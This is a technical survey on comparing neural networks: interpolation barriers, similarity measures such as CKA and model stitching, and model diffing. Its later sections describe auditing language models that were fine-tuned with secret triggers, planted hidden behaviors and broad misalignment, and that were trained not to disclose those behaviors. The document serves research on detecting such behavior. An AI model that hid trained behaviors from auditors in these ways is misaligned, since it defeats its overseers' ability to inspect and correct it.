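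To produce networks with known mechanisms, researchers added a small box to each training image, in a position that indicated the correct label. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box, while networks trained without it relied on the pictured object. Loss rose along the straight line between the weights of the two kinds of network, even after alignment, but curved low-loss paths easily connected them.

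In another experiment, Lubana and colleagues started with networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, the network usually stayed connected to the original by a barrier-free line and kept relying on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network learned to ignore the box.

The difference between these outcomes did not show up in standard accuracy. In one setting, where 60% of the original training images had a box, accuracy on images without boxes was 75.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.1% after a method that created a barrier. When the box appeared in a random position, accuracy was 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 73.4% after the barrier method. That method also trained the network to represent images with and without the box alike. Both parts were needed for the result, so creating a barrier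 was not enough to make the network use the desired mechanism.

The evidence for the conjecture is a proof for a simple network with one hidden layer and experiments on image classifiers with artificial cues. Lubana and colleagues point out that a straight line can sometimes connect networks with different mechanisms without a barrier, so the lack of a barrier does not show that two networks work the same way.

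### Fifty models that agree despite large barriers

A more recent study, Konda's *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), seems at first to contradict the conjecture. Konda trained 50 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Each had about 500,000 weights and had to predict whether an elliptic curve's rank was 0 or 1 from 128 numbers computed from the curve. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank describes how plentiful the equation's rational solutions are.

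On average, two networks gave the same answer for 99.2% of the test curves, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%. High accuracy explains much of this agreement, but the networks also tended to make the same errors. They were wrong on about 0.9% of the curves, so two networks with independent errors would have disagreed on about 1.8%. The average disagreement was 0.8%, which means a typical pair shared roughly half of its errors.

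Konda measured accuracy at 21 points on the line between each of the 1,225 pairs and defined the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with an average of 0.556. The largest corresponds to an accuracy of 11%, far below the 50% or so expected from guessing, since the two answers are almost equally common. At that point the mixed network was giving the opposite answer for most curves, rather than simply losing the information about rank.

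However, Konda did not reorder or rescale the neurons before interpolating, and notes that large barriers are expected without this alignment. The conjecture applies only to barriers that remain after alignment, so these results neither support nor refute it. They do show that a barrier between unaligned, independently trained networks is poor evidence of a behavioral difference.

Konda's results also don't undermine the finding about text classifiers. Those classifiers started from the same pretrained weights, and the low barriers within each group provided a baseline for the high barriers between groups. Konda's networks started from different random weights, and every pair had a barrier, so there was no connected group to serve as a baseline. The networks' few disagreements also showed no sign of separate clusters.

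The 50 networks would nevertheless make a good test of the conjecture, because they appear to work in broadly similar ways. All of them attended more to the prime-numbered positions in the input, which mathematically determine the rest, and in each one a simple formula could recover a quantity closely related to the rank from the internal activations. But Konda analyzed the full computation in detail for only one representative network, and did not compare which changes to the input the networks ignore, which is how Lubana and colleagues define a mechanism. If barriers remained after a thorough alignment and the networks responded alike to changes in each attribute of the input, that would count against the conjecture.

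## Similarity of internal representations

Comparing activations is more widely applicable than interpolation because the two networks only have to accept the same inputs, not share an architecture. It can also reveal differences in the middle layers of networks whose outputs match.

### From activations to matrices

Researchers run the same N inputs through both networks and record the activations at one layer of each. A layer with D neurons gives an N × D matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The rows of the two matrices correspond because the inputs are the same, but the fifth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron of the other, and the layers may have different widths. A similarity measure condenses the two matrices into one number without assuming that the columns match.

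A layer of an image network usually produces a grid of activations for each image, which researchers flatten into a single row before measuring similarity. A language model produces separate activations for every token, so researchers must either pick one token, such as the last, or average over all of them. Most measures also center each column by subtracting its mean.

Suppose the inputs are four photographs of animals, and three networks have these centered activations in a layer with two neurons:

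| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat, indoors | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| White cat, outdoors | (1, −1) | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| Black dog, outdoors | (−1, 1) | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| White dog, indoors | (−1, −1) | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

In all three networks, the first neuron separates cats from dogs. The second neuron encodes the animal's color in A and B, but the animal's location in C. A and B contain the same information and differ only in the scale of one neuron, so with suitable outgoing weights they compute the same function. B and C have almost the same activations but contain different information.

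### Centered kernel alignment

For two centered matrices X and Y, the most common version of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The entries of XᵀY are the dot products of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, so the numerator is large when neurons in the two networks vary together. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

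For A and B, XᵀY has diagonal entries 40 and 4 and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 1,616. The two factors in the denominator are 5.66 and 400.02, so the CKA is 0.71. For B and C, the only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 400. The numerator is 160,000 and the denominator is 160,016, so the CKA is 0.9999. CKA is thus higher for the pair that encodes different information than for the pair that encodes the same information. The large difference between cats and dogs dominates the score, although the next layer could still rely on the second neuron by giving it a large weight.

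CKA can equivalently be computed from the similarities between inputs. For each network, the dot products of every pair of rows form an N × N table of how similar the inputs are to one another, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating the activations or reordering the neurons doesn't affect CKA because every dot product stays the same. Multiplying all activations by the same factor doesn't affect it either, because the factor cancels out in the cosine similarity. Stretching a single neuron changes the table and therefore CKA. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also compares two such tables, usually by correlating their entries.

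CKA is misleadingly high when there are few inputs relative to neurons. For two unrelated sets of random activations, it is about D/(N + D), where D is the number of neurons and N is the number of inputs. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, that is 0.91, which looks like strong similarity, but with 10,000 inputs it is only 0.09. Murphy and colleagues identified this upward bias in a 2024 study, cited in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026).

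### Procrustes distance, canonical correlation and neighbor overlap

Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains. Its square is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 · (sum of the singular values of XᵀY).

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its main directions. In the photograph example, they are the diagonal entries of XᵀY. CKA's numerator is the sum of their squares, so the largest direction affects CKA more than it affects Procrustes distance. Researchers often scale both matrices to length 1 before computing Procrustes distance, which makes it independent of overall scale and gives it a range of 0 to 1.41.

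Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The weights can compensate for any invertible linear map that stretches or mixes the neurons, so such a map doesn't change the average.

Neighbor overlap, or Jaccard similarity, uses only the order of distances between inputs. For each input, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each representation. It divides the number of inputs that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one, and averages the result over all inputs. Changing a representation, even nonlinearly, doesn't affect the score if the lists stay the same.

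| Measure | Changes it ignores | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Shifts, rotations, reordering, overall scale | 0.71 | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes distance, scaled (0 means identical) | Shifts, rotations, reordering, overall scale | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Mean canonical correlation | Shifts and all invertible linear maps | 1 | 0.50 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 2 | Changes that keep the nearest neighbors | 1 | 0.33 |

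B is more similar to C than to A under CKA and Procrustes distance, but more similar to A under canonical correlation and neighbor overlap. Neighbor overlap also depends on the number of neighbors, k, since the overlap between B and C is 1 when k = 1.

If a measure ignores some transformation, two networks that differ only by that transformation count as identical. In their earlier survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute over how much a measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues, who proposed a measure based on canonical correlation, argued for ignoring every invertible linear map, because the next layer's weights can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed CKA, objected that such maps affect training. They also noted that when a layer has more neurons than there are input examples, a measure that ignores all these maps treats all full-rank representations as equivalent.

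The objection about training matters when searching for latent differences. Like the balanced and lopsided networks, A and B can compute the same function but respond differently to a gradient step, and a canonical correlation of 1 does not reveal this. A measure that ignores rotations can also miss relevant differences. The rotated language models in the *SpinQuant* experiments differed in how well they tolerated quantization, but CKA would give any two of them a score of 1 before quantization if the activations come from the rotated vectors.

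### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, through a small trainable layer called the stitch. The stitch is usually an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). They freeze both networks, train only the stitch, and compare the combined network's accuracy with the receiver's own.

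The test doesn't detect differences that the stitch can undo. In the photograph example, a stitch from B to A only has to divide the first neuron by 10. The test also doesn't detect differences in information that the receiver doesn't use. No affine map can recover color from C's two neurons, so stitching C into B fails if the rest of B uses the color, but succeeds if the rest of B only has to tell cats from dogs.

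*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds a stitched network's error on new data in terms of kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. Such a bound must also depend on the receiver, because B and C have a CKA of 0.9999 but stitching can still fail. The paper also suggests stitching from a randomly initialized network to measure how much of the task the stitch learns by itself.

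### The ReSi benchmark

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so it is hard to tell which measure is right. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built cases in which part of the answer is known. Their benchmark, *ReSi*, applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets, covering images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

Two of its six tests use the networks' outputs as the standard. For each dataset, the team trained ten networks that differed only in random seed, then checked whether pairs with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy or in individual predictions.

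The other tests use differences that the team created. For three of them, the team trained groups of five networks under different conditions and checked whether a measure rated networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. In the first, the groups differed in how many of their training labels were random, from none to all. In the second, the training data contained an artificial shortcut, a feature that revealed the correct label more reliably for some groups than for others. In the third, the groups differed in the amount of augmentation, which alters training examples without affecting their labels. The last test compares layers within one network, on the assumption that nearby layers are more similar than distant ones.

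No measure was best for every type of data. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbor overlap, which researchers rarely use, ranked first for images. Orthogonal Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while RSA did not stand out.

The table gives some of the results for one architecture and dataset in each domain. The columns on output differences give the correlation between a measure's scores and the differences in predictions, signed so that higher is better. In the shortcut columns, 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly.

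| Measure | Outputs, graphs | Outputs, language | Outputs, images | Shortcuts, graphs | Shortcuts, language | Shortcuts, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, scaled to length 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, not scaled | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Neighbor overlap | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
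| Weighted canonical correlation | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

The two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they scale the matrices first, but on graphs this changed the correlation with output differences from 0.63 to −0.18. Every measure in the table separated the shortcut groups almost perfectly in the image network, but none did in the language model. A measure that detects reliance on shortcuts in one domain may therefore miss it in another.

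The benchmark is less informative about networks that behave alike. Its output tests score a measure by how well it tracks differences that comparing predictions would already reveal. In the shortcut test, Klabunde and colleagues recorded activations on inputs with random shortcuts, where networks that rely on the shortcut should give different answers from those that don't. The researchers acknowledge that networks with identical behavior could work differently inside, which would affect the scores. They also tested only classifiers and, except when comparing layers, only the last hidden layer.

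### Dependence on the chosen inputs

A similarity score describes two networks on a particular set of inputs. If every black animal in the photographs were indoors and every white one outdoors, networks B and C would have identical activations, and no measure could distinguish them. Detecting the difference requires photographs in which color and location vary separately.

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much the choice of images matters. They computed CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The correlation averaged 0.756 across all pairs of datasets (standard deviation 0.124), which means that the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the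 variation in the scores on another.

The ranking of model pairs by similarity is fairly consistent across datasets, but the scores often change. Scores were stable for pairs with very high or very low average similarity and varied most for pairs in the middle. Rankings from medical images and photographs of aircraft agreed poorly with those from almost every other dataset. A developer who plans to use a model on specialized data should measure similarity on that data.

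The consistency of the rankings depended more on how the models were trained than on their architecture or size. Rankings were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent in comparisons involving models trained to classify labeled images.

The link between similarity and performance also depended on the dataset. On datasets limited to one kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, but on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity.

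### Similar outputs from dissimilar representations

A 2025 theorem by Nielsen and colleagues shows the opposite failure, where two models can have nearly identical outputs even though no linear map relates their last-layer representations. Shuffling the answer vectors changes which answers are neighbors, so the two models favor the same answer but disagree on which comes second. Lengthening the vectors makes that disagreement's contribution to the KL divergence negligible.

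In a simulation, increasing the length of the answer vectors from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001. The same construction yields two models that have unrelated representations and arbitrarily low training loss.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained with different seeds. They gave the classifiers a last hidden layer with only two dimensions so they could plot it. In one classifier, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical. This pair therefore shows only that models with equal loss can have different representations. The evidence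 that this can also happen when outputs are nearly identical comes from the proof and the simulation.

The paper also defines a stricter distance between output distributions, the log-likelihood variance distance, for which closeness does carry over to the representations. Its main part works as follows:

1. For one possible answer, take the logarithm of the probability that each model gives it on every input.
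2. Divide each model's values by a scale factor, which is the standard deviation across inputs of the log ratio between that answer's probability and a fixed reference answer's.
3. Subtract one model's values from the other's and take the standard deviation of the result across inputs.
4. Repeat for the other answers, then do the same with the roles of inputs and answers exchanged, and keep the largest value.

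Two more terms, which have a small weight, compare the scale factors. The distance uses logarithms, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. In the simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

If this distance is at most ε and the last layer has M dimensions, the theorem guarantees that the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. The theorem compares each model's vectors after combining them with its own answer vectors, which removes differences that don't affect the outputs. The limit is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M). With two dimensions, ε must be below 0.25, but the two image classifiers were about 1.55 apart. With 4,096 dimensions, a plausible width for a language model, ε must be below about 0.00012. The theorem also covers only the last layer, and extending it to earlier ones is an open problem.

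It is unclear how often training produces such mismatched representations. On an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, wider networks learned more similar representations, and distributions that were closer by the stricter distance. Large networks may therefore avoid the worst cases the theorem allows.

### Similar representations in networks that are organized differently

A high similarity score can also hide differences in what individual neurons respond to. Rotating network A's activations by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to a mixture of species and color instead of just one. The distances between photographs all stay the same, so CKA is 1.

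Bertram and colleagues created such a difference by training small networks to recognize handwritten digits with a second loss that pulled together the responses of neurons with the same preferred digit. This produced groups of specialist neurons, while neurons in ordinary networks responded to several digits. They trained 20 networks of each kind. CKA averaged 0.976 both when they compared ordinary networks with each other and when they compared specialist networks with ordinary ones. RSA and a Procrustes score also showed no significant difference between the two comparisons.

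The team then treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs. They compared how these points are arranged using Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which looks for the matching of two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. This method compares the columns of the activation matrix, which correspond to neurons, while CKA compares the rows, which correspond to inputs. The resulting similarity was 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.502 for the specialized ones.

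The networks also differed in ways that the second loss did not directly target. In the specialized networks, neurons that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to one another. In one layer, a score for this rose from 0.277 to 0.501. Different digits also shared fewer neurons, according to an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to each answer. These results suggest that the networks use different circuits, but the team did not switch neurons off to confirm which ones each answer depends on.

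The evidence for a difference in robustness is weaker. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the specialized ones 28.2%. This difference was statistically significant overall, but not at any single level of blur. The two kinds of network also behaved slightly differently on clear images, where their accuracy was 98.6% and 98.3%. That difference was statistically significant too, so a sensitive enough test of outputs would have found it.

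The experiment shows that CKA can miss a large change in how neurons are organized, at least in a small network trained to have such a change. It doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces these changes. CKA was still somewhat sensitive, since making the second loss five times stronger lowered CKA relative to an ordinary network to 0.936.

Recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice point to a related weakness. Bertram and colleagues compared a random 5% of the neurons with the full set, and the CKA and RSA scores were close to the maximum. A high score may therefore reflect only a small part of a layer, without showing what the other neurons do.

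### Stitching networks that rely on different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can join networks that rely on entirely different information. Stitching measures whether a representation is usable, so a successful stitch doesn't show that two networks perform the same computation.

They used images in which each digit always appeared on the same background color, so a network could classify them by shape or by color. To control which cue a network learned, they trained some networks on images where only the shape predicted the label and others on images where only the color did. When they stitched the color networks into a shape network at each of five layers, the combination was always more accurate than the shape network alone. By the usual standard, the two kinds of network were fully compatible.

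The color networks might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain colored images with no digits and stitched it into a network that had learned grayscale digits. They also trained and tested the stitch on the plain colors. The stitched network was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. Stitching still succeeded when they replaced the sender with random noise grouped into ten clusters, one per class. In another experiment, they stitched a network trained on birdsong to one trained on photographs.

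Stitching succeeds here because the sender already groups its inputs into separate clusters. In a layer with at least nine neurons, an affine map can generally send ten cluster centers to any ten chosen points. The stitch only has to move the "red" cluster to where the receiver represents zeros. Success therefore shows that the sender separates the classes, but not which cue it uses.

Comparisons of layers led to similar warnings. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez et al., 2022) reported unexpectedly high accuracy from stitching small image networks, even when a late layer of one fed into a much earlier layer of the other. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) found that training a stitch on the task can make very distant layers appear highly similar.

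### A correction based on what each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) proposed a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. Two networks that rely on the same cues should also ignore the same changes to an input. For example, a network that uses only color gives the same activations for a red zero and a red seven, but a network that uses shape gives different activations.

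The test trains the stitch on artificial inputs that the sender cannot distinguish from real ones:

1. Start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the chosen layer nearly match those for a real training image.
2. Do this for every training image, which gives a set of artificial images.
3. Run the artificial images through the complete receiver and record its outputs or its activations.
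4. Train the stitch so that the stitched network reproduces those recordings on the artificial images.
5. Test the stitched network on real images and measure how closely its predictions agree with the receiver's.

If the receiver also treats the artificial images like the real ones, the stitch learns a mapping that works on real images. Otherwise, it learns the wrong mapping and agreement falls. The targets must come from the receiver because the sender's activations and the original labels are nearly the same for the real and the artificial images, so training on those labels would miss the difference.

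Athanasiadis and colleagues tried the method on image classifiers, including one that had learned to rely on a colored pixel that revealed the class. Ordinary stitching of this classifier into a normal one still produced high agreement at the deeper layers. With the artificial images, agreement quickly fell to chance. It fell less when the sender differed from the receiver only in its random seed, and this smaller drop is a baseline for judging the larger one.

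The method also made the stitch much less likely to learn its own shortcut. When the team added colored pixels that neither network had seen in training, ordinary stitches used them to predict the class, while stitches trained on the artificial images mostly did not.

The correction also changed an earlier conclusion. Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that, under stitching, ordinary networks were similar to adversarially robust ones, which are trained to resist small malicious changes in the input. The new test showed differences between the two kinds, and robust networks resembled one another more than other pairs did.

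The main results held for several architectures, but only in image classification. No version of the method was best for every architecture, and versions that allowed closer agreement tended to be more prone to learning shortcuts. The method also takes more computation than ordinary stitching because it optimizes a new input for every training image. Athanasiadis and colleagues judged its results by whether they matched intuition, since there is no independent way to establish how similar two networks' computations are.

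## Finding which internal features differ

A similarity score such as CKA measures how much two networks differ but doesn't identify what differs. To find that out, researchers have to examine individual neurons or features and work out what each one does. This is easiest in very small networks, where they can look at every neuron.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same image of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and returns the pixel's color. Running the network once for every pixel produces the whole image, so the image is a complete record of the network's behavior at that resolution, which nobody could make for a language model.

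The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed 15 images at a time, and a visitor picked one or more as parents. The software then produced the next generation by randomly changing the parents' weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no set target and could continue breeding one another's images. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical, and later face-like, long before any looked like a skull.

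Kumar and colleagues first rearranged the evolved network into standard layers without changing its computation. They then made the second network by giving the same architecture random weights and training it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels, its image looked identical to the evolved network's.

They also displayed each hidden neuron as an image, coloring every pixel by the neuron's activation there, from red for low to blue for high. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of the neuron images are distinct, because many neurons carry an earlier pattern forward. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches and fine ripples, and the skull becomes symmetrical only at the output layer.

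In a weight sweep, the team varied one weight, kept the others fixed and redrew the image at each value. One weight in the evolved network changed how wide the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distorted the skull and broke its symmetry. The team chose which sweeps to print, trying to show both networks at their best, and released the full set. Sweeps of the butterfly and apple networks gave similar results, and one weight in the evolved apple network only swung the stem.

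Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization fractured, because the network computes the two halves of the skull separately, and entangled, because changing one part of the image disturbs others. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce this kind of organization, and that it makes networks worse at generalizing, creating and learning.

The trained network might contain orderly features spread over combinations of neurons, so the team looked for them with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most. The resulting images were only slightly more orderly. When the team swept groups of weights in random directions, the evolved network's images still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's did not. The two networks therefore respond differently to weight changes however one divides up the neurons, although random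 directions could easily miss a few orderly ones.

### What the skull implies for larger models

The comparison is strong evidence that very different computations can produce the same output. The cause of the difference is less clear, because the evolved network, unlike the trained one, was shaped by human selection, grew gradually from a small network and had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley that used the same kind of evolution but set Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, which suggests that having a target matters, though size is only an indirect sign of disorganization.

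The weight sweeps are also the only evidence for the claim about learning. A more direct test would be to fine-tune both networks to draw the skull with a new expression and compare their loss curves.

It is much less clear that the result extends to language models. A network trained on one skull is given no evidence that skulls in general are symmetrical, while a language model is trained on many examples of most regularities. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify a fractured network, and propose training on many skulls to test this.

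Most of their examples from large models are mistakes in outputs. GPT-3, for instance, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but it could have learned either a single method of adding or a separate way to count animals. Such mistakes can't show that two models with the same behavior differ inside. The studies they cite of networks' internals are more relevant. One found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board with many narrow rules for particular squares. But none of this shows how common fractured organization is in current models, or how much it harms them.

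Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, including Kumar, rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which process both images and text, in place of human visitors (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). They took a skull that the models had bred, which was cruder than the original, and added values between −1 and 1 to each weight in turn. The image changed fairly smoothly and mostly still resembled a skull, but they found no weight that neatly controlled a mouth or an eye. They displayed the weights that altered the image most, so a weight that moved only a small feature might not have appeared.

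This result suggests that a network can respond to weight changes in an orderly way without human taste guiding its evolution. However, Earle and colleagues compared their sweeps with those of the earlier trained network instead of training a second network to draw their own skull, and they note that both the skulls and the search algorithms differed. Their system was also partly goal-directed, since they instructed the models to evolve images resembling familiar objects.

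### Average activation differences

Inspecting every neuron in a language model is impractical, so model diffing usually compares a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. The copy's neurons usually stay aligned with the original's, so researchers can directly subtract one model's activations from the other's.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with text unrelated to the fine-tuning:

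1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both models and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result at each of the five positions.
3. Insert each average difference into the model while it processes a prompt whose pattern is to repeat the current word, and record which words it predicts.
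4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read what it writes.

For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the third step produced words such as "Culinary", and the fourth made the model answer a request for a joke with something like a recipe.

The team tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had trained on harmful advice in one area, such as medicine, and had become more broadly misaligned. Another six played a game in which they kept a word secret, and the last had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

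An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. A second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 usually meant the agent had identified only the general topic. The table gives the share of cases that reached each grade.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
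| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences helped far more than extra prompts did, but they usually revealed the topic without the details. Replacing the agent or the grader with other language models did not clearly change the scores.

### Why narrow training leaves readable traces

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. To test this, they ran both models on the same text. They took the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the average difference between the models, and replaced it with the corresponding part of the original model's activation. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tried. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of them, so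 the constant signal had been making their predictions worse there. In the third, a Gemma model, it rose slightly, about as much as when they made the same replacement along unrelated directions.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. The team kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 added samples reduced the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was largest for a small Llama model, whose traces had almost vanished with the smallest amount of web text, so part of that reduction may reflect weaker learning.

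These results limit what researchers can conclude from narrowly trained test models. Researchers use these models because they already know the correct answer, but the narrow training also makes that answer unusually easy to detect. In a separate check, the broad fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. A method that finds a planted fact about cakes may therefore miss a behavior that a model learned from varied data. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data while still teaching the model the intended behavior.

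### A shared dictionary of features

Averaging also hides changes that occur only on particular inputs. If fine-tuning shifts the activations by some vector on only one text in a thousand, the average difference is a thousandth of that vector and is probably too small to distinguish from other changes.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, can detect such occasional changes because it analyzes each input separately. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept that people can recognize from the texts that activate it.

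A crosscoder processes the activations of both models on the same token, h₁ and h₂, and computes one strength fⱼ for each feature j. Each feature has two vectors, uⱼ for the original model and vⱼ for the fine-tuned one, which together should reconstruct the activations:

h₁ ≈ Σ fⱼuⱼ and h₂ ≈ Σ fⱼvⱼ.

Training minimizes the squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty, λ Σ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖), which keeps most features inactive on any one token. If uⱼ is close to zero and vⱼ is not, feature j appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Researchers then read the texts that activate the feature most strongly to guess what it represents.

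The penalty can make shared features look exclusive to one model. Suppose a concept contributes 0.3 to the original model's activations and 1 to the fine-tuned model's, and λ is 0.6. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of size x, the loss for the original model is (0.3 − x)² + 0.6x, which is lowest when x is 0. The loss for the fine-tuned model is (1 − x)² + 0.6x, which is lowest when x is 0.7. The crosscoder therefore assigns the concept to the fine-tuned model alone, although the original represents it at 30% of the strength.

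Researchers can detect this error by measuring how strongly each apparently exclusive feature occurs in both models' real activations. In the example, the fit gives a ratio of 0.3, whereas a truly exclusive feature would give zero. A better remedy is to drop the penalty and instead limit how many features can be active. The small contribution is then no longer penalized and remains in the dictionary.

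The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate copies, one per model. A crosscoder can therefore represent a shared concept as two features that each look exclusive to one model. Limiting the number of active features discourages this, because the two copies count twice toward the limit.

A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations, so that it learns only features that differ. A feature found by either method may still have no effect on behavior. To test this, researchers can add the feature to the original model's activations and check whether the model's outputs become more like those of the fine-tuned model.

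### Training a model to describe a weight change

Activation methods depend on the chosen text, and a feature behind a secret trigger may never become active. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to avoid this by training a model to describe how fine-tuning had changed it:

1. Fine-tune 4,760 copies of one model with small LoRA adapters, each of which makes the model mention a different topic, such as basketball, but only after a secret three-digit code.
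2. Train one further adapter on 4,660 of these copies. When added to any of them, it should make the copy answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
3. Add this describing adapter to the 100 remaining copies, ask the same question without giving the code, and have a language model grade the answers from 1 to 5.

On Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 on average, compared with 1.21 when the same question was asked without the describing adapter. A language model that guessed the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The method also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, which the describing adapter had never encountered in training. The method can therefore reveal a difference that ordinary prompts almost never bring out.

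Goel and colleagues trained a second describing adapter on models that had learned about invented news events, and used it to generate the headline. They then tested each adapter on the kind of model the other had been trained on.

| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Score on hidden topics | Score on news events |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news events | 1.22 | 4.22 |
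| Asking without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The adapters were almost useless on the kind of change they had not been trained to describe. This seriously limits their use to an auditor, who usually doesn't know what kind of change to expect. Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to small, uniform training sets and suggest that more varied ones might help.

The method could not recover the triggers either. The team trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but the adapters got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models. The team suggests that working backward from a circuit that recognizes a code may be much harder than activating the behavior the code unlocks. An auditor could therefore learn that a model has a hidden behavior related to basketball without learning what triggers it.

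### An audit of 56 models with planted behaviors

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) provides a harder test using AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behavior. All the models were trained not to disclose their planted behavior. Some learned the behavior from synthetic documents and others by imitating transcripts.

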